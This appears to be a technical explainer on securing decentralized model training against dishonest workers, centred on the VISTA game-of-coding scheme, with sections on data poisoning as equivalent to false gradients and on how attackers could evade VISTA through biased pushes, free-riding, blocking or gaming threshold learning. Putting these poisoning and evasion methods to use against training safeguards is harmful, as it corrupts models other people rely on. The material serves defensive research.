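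At first, the researchers couldn't get the judge to work on code, which is harder to assess. The 2026 version reports that the defences stop every attack tested except one that makes correct answers needlessly long. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test answers written to fool the judge. They also warn that harmless-looking answers might carry hidden signals that teach bad behaviour on unrelated tasks, an attack they consider virtually impossible to defend against.

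### When false data can replace a false gradient

An attacker who can't send a false gradient may get the same result by computing a correct gradient on false data. Suppose ten workers each hold one number a and report w − a, so that training moves w to the average of their numbers. Nine honest workers hold 1, and the tenth wants the model to settle at 2. At w = 2 the honest reports add up to 9, so the tenth worker must report −9 to cancel them. It can send that number directly, or it can claim that its data point is 11 and correctly compute 2 − 11. Anyone who repeats the computation with 11 will also get −9.

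*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* proves a general version of this for systems in which each participant trains a personal model linked to a shared one. If an attacker can move the shared model to a chosen target by sending false gradients that converge to a fixed value, the attacker can also move it as close to that target as they like with some false dataset. The converse also holds. In a test on MNIST, an attacker who wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on outweighed 60,000 honest examples with about 2,000 fabricated ones.

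The proof requires a convex loss and enough data to determine each participant's personal model. Deep networks don't meet these conditions. For example, swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so the data can't determine a unique set of parameters. The result still applies if participants train only the last layer.

For whole networks, the evidence is experimental. A small colour image contains only 3,072 numbers, while a network may have millions of parameters, so false images cannot produce every possible gradient. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) let an attacker choose new false images at every step to imitate a harmful gradient. This was generally less effective than sending the gradient directly, but in the worst cases, poisoning as little as 1 per cent of the data reduced a network's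 accuracy to that of random guessing.

False gradients also have an advantage that the equivalence doesn't cover. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) study how well a model performs on new data by measuring how much its loss on any input can change when one honest training example changes. For convex losses, they prove that if f of n workers are dishonest, false data increases this sensitivity by order f/(n − f). Close to the honest-majority limit, false gradients increase it by at least order √(f/(n − 2f)). With 49 dishonest workers out of 100, these are about 1 and 5, ignoring constants. The gap exists because a worker sending false gradients can watch the others and change its behaviour at any time, while a data poisoner in their model has to choose its data before training starts.

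Replay is therefore useful even when workers choose their own data, provided they must commit to it in advance. It restricts a dishonest worker to gradients that real data can produce and stops it from adapting during the run. But a worker that correctly processes its own backdoor examples still passes, unless the coordinator assigns the batches, as in Verde. Gauntlet gives up this protection by letting workers train on extra text of their choice.

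## VISTA and training when most workers are dishonest

Krum and every other rule that uses only the workers' reports fail once half of the workers are dishonest, and a Sybil attack can add that many dishonest workers. VISTA, which Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues published in May 2026, is designed to train a model even then. It relies on the dishonest workers wanting to be paid.

VISTA builds on the *game of coding*. Coding theory studies how to recover data when some of the stored or transmitted pieces are wrong, and its guarantees hold only when the correct pieces outnumber the wrong ones by some margin. The simplest code is repetition, which here means asking several workers for the same gradient. In 2024 Akbari Nodehi and colleagues combined repetition with game theory, starting with two workers who each report a single number.

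### One payment rule for everyone

In VISTA the coordinator asks every worker for the same gradient. It accepts the reports only if every pair agrees to within ηΔ, where Δ is the largest error an honest worker can make and η is the acceptance threshold:

‖Yᵤ − Yᵥ‖ ≤ ηΔ for all workers u and v

If every pair of reports agrees to within ηΔ, the coordinator pays all the workers, honest or not, combines the reports and updates the model. Otherwise, it pays nobody and leaves the model unchanged. Two honest reports can differ by as much as 2Δ, so η is at least 2.

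At least one worker must be honest, since otherwise the workers could all agree on any vector they liked. If one is honest, the others have to report a vector close to its own to get paid, and the coordinator doesn't need to know which worker is honest.

The coordinator and the dishonest workers play a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. The coordinator publishes the parameters and the threshold, and the dishonest workers, whom the theory treats as a single party, then choose their errors. They know the true gradient but not the honest worker's error, so they can't be sure a report near the limit will pass.

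Instead of a saboteur, the game of coding assumes a *rational adversary*, whose utility rises with two things: the mean squared error of the estimates that the coordinator accepts, and the probability that it accepts them. The VISTA experiments use

utility = log(mean squared error) + λ log(probability of acceptance)

where λ is the weight the dishonest party puts on acceptance. The utility covers one round at a time, so this adversary is short-sighted and never gives up something now for an advantage later.

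### An example with two workers

Suppose the gradient is a single number and Δ = 1. One worker is honest, and its error h is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The other is dishonest and reports the true gradient plus a. The coordinator averages the two reports, so its estimate is wrong by (h + a)/2. It accepts the reports if h and a differ by at most η.

At η = 2, a shift of 1 always passes. The mean squared error is then 1/3, a quarter of the average of (h + 1)². A shift of 2 passes only if h is positive, which happens half the time. In those rounds, h lies between 0 and 1, and the mean squared error is 19/12.

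| Threshold η | Shift | Share of rounds accepted | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.58 |
| 4 | 3 | 100% | 2.33 |

Two honest workers would produce a mean squared error of 1/6. Loosening the threshold from 2 to 4 lets the dishonest worker do seven times as much damage with no risk to its pay.

A negative shift gives the same results as a positive one. If the dishonest worker flips a coin each round to choose the sign, the estimate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low but right on average, or *unbiased*.

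The worker chooses the shift that gives it the highest utility. In their tutorial, Akbari Nodehi and colleagues work through an example with λ = 0.75. At η = 2, a shift of 1 gives the worker a utility of −1.10, and a shift of 2 gives −0.06. The worker's best shift is about 2.26, which passes 37 per cent of the time and causes a mean squared error of 2.10. At η = 6.75, the best shift is about 6.14, which passes 81 per cent of the time and causes a mean squared error of 10.07.

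If the dishonest worker cares more about its pay, with λ = 7.5, its best response to η = 2 is a shift of 1. The coordinator then accepts every round and the error is as small as possible, so it has no reason to loosen the threshold. It faces a difficult choice only if the worker will risk its pay to do more damage.

### Frequent updates or accurate ones

For training, the coordinator has to weigh how often it can update the model against how good the updates are. If the accepted estimates are unbiased, the descent inequality gives an expected fall in the loss of at least

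p[γ(1 − Lγ/2)‖g‖² − (L/2)γ²σ²]

where p is the probability of acceptance, σ² is the mean squared error, and L is again the rate at which the gradient can change. The error term contains γ² while the progress term contains mainly γ, so smaller steps reduce the damage faster than they reduce the progress. A constant error in one direction doesn't have this convenient property.

Take the loss w²/2, a step size of 0.1 and the dishonest worker with λ = 0.75. The expected fall in the loss per round is then:

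| Length of the gradient | Strict threshold (η = 2) | Loose threshold (η = 6.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.51 | 7.63 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | −0.021 |

When the gradient is long, the loose threshold is better because it lets through more than twice as many updates and the errors hardly matter. The strict threshold is better when the length is below about 0.94, and at 0.5 the loose threshold makes the loss rise. The best threshold therefore changes during training.

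### How VISTA sets the threshold

VISTA loosens the threshold while the gradient is long and tightens it as the gradient shrinks. In each round it aims for an error in proportion to the gradient:

σ² = c‖g‖²

The coordinator chooses the constant c in advance, then looks up the smallest η at which the dishonest workers' best response produces this σ². If even η = 2 allows a larger error, it uses η = 2, and it also sets an upper limit on η. With c = 1 and the worker from the example, the coordinator would set η to about 6.75 for a gradient of length 3.2, and to 2 for any length below 1.45.

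The coordinator has to announce η before the workers compute the gradient, so it doesn't yet know the gradient's length. VISTA estimates the length from a running average of the accepted gradients, giving the newest a weight of 0.1. The first threshold is halfway between the lowest and highest allowed.

The coordinator updates the model, the running average and the threshold η only when it accepts a round. The step size is constant while η is above 2. Once η reaches 2, the coordinator can't reduce the errors further by tightening the threshold, so it shortens the steps instead. After τ accepted rounds at that threshold, the step size is its initial value divided by √(τ + 1).

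The choice of c matters, but not very much. In a test on a function of one variable, values of 0.1, 1 and 10 all worked well. With c = 0.01, the threshold fell to 2 almost immediately, the coordinator rejected most rounds, and training was slower than with a fixed threshold of 35. Very large values would instead keep the threshold too loose. The running average retains about a nineteenth of the variance of the errors, so with c above 19 these remaining errors alone could have this effect, even where the true gradient was zero.

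### What the convergence theorem assumes

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that after T rounds of VISTA, the smallest expected squared gradient length in any round so far is at most of order

ln T/√T

Apart from the logarithm, this is the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The proof treats the two phases separately. While η is above 2, the error is at most c times the squared gradient, so the progress term always outweighs it if the step is small enough. Once η reaches 2, the error stops shrinking, and the proof uses the decreasing step sizes instead. The squares of the step sizes add up to about ln T and the step sizes themselves to at least about √T. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the bound.

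The theorem requires the gradient to change at a rate of at most L and the loss to have a lower limit. The initial step size can be at most 1/(L(1 + c)). The theorem also assumes that an oracle gives the coordinator the true length of the gradient, so it doesn't cover the running average that VISTA uses in practice. The coordinator must know the acceptance probability and the error that each threshold will produce, which requires knowing the dishonest workers' utility. The accepted estimates must be unbiased.

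Finally, the probability of acceptance must never fall below some positive minimum, and the full bound divides by that minimum. If the coordinator accepts one round in a hundred, the bound is a hundred times larger than if it accepts every round, but the rate in T is the same. In the example with η = 2, two workers each compute a gradient in every round and the coordinator accepts 37 per cent of rounds, so each update takes 5.4 gradient computations on average. The honest worker also goes unpaid in the other 63 per cent of rounds and may leave as a result.

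### The experiments

The researchers tested VISTA on two artificial functions and two image networks:

| Test | Parameters | Rounds | Range of η | λ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional function | 1 | 2,000 | 2 to 60 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Three-dimensional function | 3 | 10,000 | 2 to 240 | 0.03 | 1 |
| LeNet on MNIST | 23,942 | 5,000 | 2 to 24 | 0.0003 | 15 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 11,173,962 | 5,000 | 2 to 80 | 0.00001 | 5 |

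On the three-dimensional function, averaged over 12,000 runs, a fixed threshold of 60 made fast progress at first and then stalled. A fixed threshold of 10 started slowly but eventually overtook it. Throughout the run, VISTA did better than every fixed threshold tested. The pattern was similar for ResNet-18, where VISTA started at η = 41, tightened the threshold during training and had the best training loss overall. The ResNet-18 results come from 16 runs with batches of 128 images and measure training loss, not accuracy on new images.

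Only the one-dimensional test had a dishonest majority, with up to nine dishonest workers out of ten. The other three tests each had one honest and one dishonest worker. The two artificial functions have no lower bound, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The comparison favours VISTA on step size. With a fixed threshold, the step size fell after every accepted round and was a tenth of its initial value after 100 accepted rounds. VISTA kept its full step size as long as the threshold stayed above 2. Some of VISTA's advantage may therefore come from its longer steps, although Akbari Nodehi and colleagues write that the comparison isolates the effect of changing the threshold.

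The dishonest worker in the ResNet-18 test also had unusual preferences, closer to a saboteur's than to those of someone who wants a reward. With λ = 0.00001, it would let its chance of payment fall from certainty to one in 10⁴³² if this raised the mean squared error by 1 per cent. The researchers say they chose each weight to give a meaningful trade-off between acceptance and error, and that this trade-off depends on the number of dimensions.

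The need for such a small weight suggests that the trade-off may matter less in large models. In a space with millions of dimensions, an honest worker's random error has a length of almost exactly Δ and is almost at right angles to any shift the dishonest worker can choose. At η = 2, nearly every shift shorter than √3Δ therefore passes and nearly every longer one fails. A worker that cared much about its pay would stay just below this limit, so the coordinator would accept almost every round and could keep η at 2 from the start. VISTA's changing threshold helps mainly against workers that put very little weight on payment.

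### Why extra accounts don't increase the error

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that a dishonest party gains nothing from extra accounts in the game of coding if each report is a single number, one worker is honest, and the coordinator uses the midpoint between the highest and lowest reports as its estimate. The best threshold, the dishonest party's utility and the coordinator's guaranteed utility are then the same whether there is one dishonest worker or more.

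Only the highest and lowest reports affect whether the coordinator accepts and what it estimates. If the dishonest accounts supply both, the honest report lies between them, and the two false reports partly cancel. The party controlling these accounts does at least as well by sending its most extreme report from all of them, which is no better than sending it from one.

Using the midpoint as the estimate keeps the error from growing with the number of dishonest accounts. Suppose Δ = 1, η = 4, the honest worker reports the exact value, and the dishonest accounts all add 3. The midpoint is wrong by 1.5 whether there is one dishonest account or nine. A plain average is wrong by 1.5 with one dishonest account and by 2.7 with nine. VISTA's description allows a plain average as the estimate, but a coordinator that used one with more than two workers would lose this protection.

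The proof also covers only the acceptance probability and the error, not the number of payments. If the coordinator pays each account, an attacker with nine accounts collects nine rewards for the same report, so a Sybil attack remains profitable even though it doesn't make the estimate worse.

Gradients are vectors, and the theory for vectors is less complete. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) solves the game for vectors of any length, but only for two workers. No one has yet solved it for more, so the tests on image networks used only two.

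Adding honest workers doesn't always help either, because every pair has to agree. At η = 2, a shift of 2 passes half the time with one honest worker but only a quarter of the time with two, since both honest errors have to be positive. The dishonest workers would then choose a different shift. In one example from the tutorial, the coordinator was worse off with more honest workers.

### Learning what the dishonest workers want

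To use VISTA, a coordinator needs to know how dishonest workers will respond to each threshold, and it seldom knows this when the workers are strangers. The coordinator can observe how often reports pass, but it can't measure the error directly because it doesn't know the true gradient.

*Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) offers a way around this for single numbers. For any threshold and probability of acceptance, there is a largest mean squared error that dishonest workers can cause, and a rational adversary always causes it. The coordinator can calculate this error without knowing the adversary's utility. It tries each of several thresholds many times, estimates the probability of acceptance from the results, calculates the corresponding error, and keeps the threshold that suits it best.

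This can take many trials. Suppose there are 25 candidate thresholds, and the coordinator's utility changes by at most 1 as the probability of acceptance goes from 0 to 1. The published formula then requires about 5,500 trials of each threshold, or 138,000 in all, to come within 0.1 of the best utility with 95 per cent confidence. A refined version saves trials by dropping poor thresholds early.

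That method evaluates only the final threshold. In training, every trial also changes the model, so a bad threshold does harm while the coordinator is testing it. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) therefore counts the utility lost in every round. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues leave combining such learning with VISTA to future work.

The learning method also assumes that workers are short-sighted. A patient worker could deliberately fail at strict thresholds during the trials until the coordinator settled on a loose one, and then exploit it. The tutorial lists this as an open problem.

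The assumed utility doesn't describe a free-rider, because it ignores the cost of computing a gradient. At η = 2, a worker that sends a vector of zeros always passes if the true gradient is no longer than Δ. At η = 41, where the ResNet-18 test began, zeros would pass until the gradient was longer than 40Δ. The worker collects its full reward for no work, and the average of its report and an honest one is half as long as it should be. Training would continue more slowly, and the estimates would be biased.

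### How one worker can block training

VISTA can withstand a dishonest majority only if the dishonest workers all want to be paid. Every pair of reports has to agree, so a single worker that doesn't care about the reward can halt training by sending a very large vector in every round. Krum would discard that report and continue training.

The tutorial concedes that the coordinator recovers nothing if dishonest workers place no value on acceptance. It also includes a milder case, in which the dishonest worker has some interest in acceptance but still gets fairly high utility without it. The coordinator's best threshold is then 2, and it accepts no reports. The researchers argue that rewards make such workers unusual in decentralized systems. That may be true of most participants, but a competitor or someone betting on the project's failure could gain more from blocking it than from the reward.

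A faulty machine could do the same by accident. If each of 100 workers sent a bad report in 1 per cent of rounds, all 100 would agree in only about 37 per cent of rounds. The coordinator could try removing whichever worker disagreed with the rest, but a dishonest majority could use this rule to remove the honest one. Deposits alone wouldn't solve the problem either, because a disagreement between two reports doesn't show which worker should lose its money.

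### A persistent push in one direction

The assumption that accepted gradients are unbiased is even harder to justify, because an attacker who wants to steer the model would push it the same way in every round. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues argue that a short-sighted adversary's best strategy is symmetric, so its errors cancel on average. They argue that a persistent push would require an adversary that plans over many rounds, a case they leave to future work.

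Akbari Nodehi and colleagues' result for vectors weakens this reply. They prove that, for two workers, the probability of acceptance and the mean squared error depend on the length of the dishonest error but not its direction, because the honest error is equally likely to point any way. The best strategy they construct picks a random direction each round, but a worker that always picked the same direction would get the same utility. A short-sighted worker therefore has no reason to prefer the random choice, and even a slight interest in steering the model would make it choose a fixed direction.

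In the two-worker example with η = 2, a dishonest worker that adds 1 to every report always passes. This makes the estimate too high by 0.5 on average, and any recurring error stalls training short of the minimum.

The damage could be greater while the threshold is loose. VISTA tolerates an error √c times as long as the gradient, which is 2.2 times with the ResNet-18 setting and 3.9 times with the LeNet setting. Random errors of this size largely cancel, but an error that always points against the gradient can reverse the update. The running average can't separate a persistent error from the true gradient. If c is well above 1, an error in a fixed direction makes the gradient seem longer, so the coordinator loosens the threshold and the worker can add a larger error, until the threshold reaches its upper limit. The theorem doesn't cover this feedback because it assumes that the coordinator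 knows the gradient's true length.

A later paper, *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026), proves that workers gain no advantage by fitting their errors to the gradient, for any number of workers or dimensions. For every strategy that does this, another ignores the true value and has the same probability of acceptance and the same mean squared error. It draws its errors from the average of all the distributions that the original strategy would have used.

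Training depends on more than those two quantities. Suppose the true gradient is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and at η = 5 the dishonest worker shifts its report by 4 in the opposite direction. Ignoring the honest worker's error, the two reports average −1 when the gradient is 1, and 1 when it is −1, so every update goes the wrong way. The equivalent strategy adds or subtracts 4 at random. When the gradient is 1, the estimate is either −1 or 3, which is correct on average. Both strategies pass every time and have the same mean squared error, but with small steps, training makes progress under the random strategy and fails under the other.

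With one honest and one dishonest worker, worker momentum would expose a lasting difference between them but not which one was wrong. To find out, the coordinator would have to check the workers' computation, for example with a referee like Verde's.
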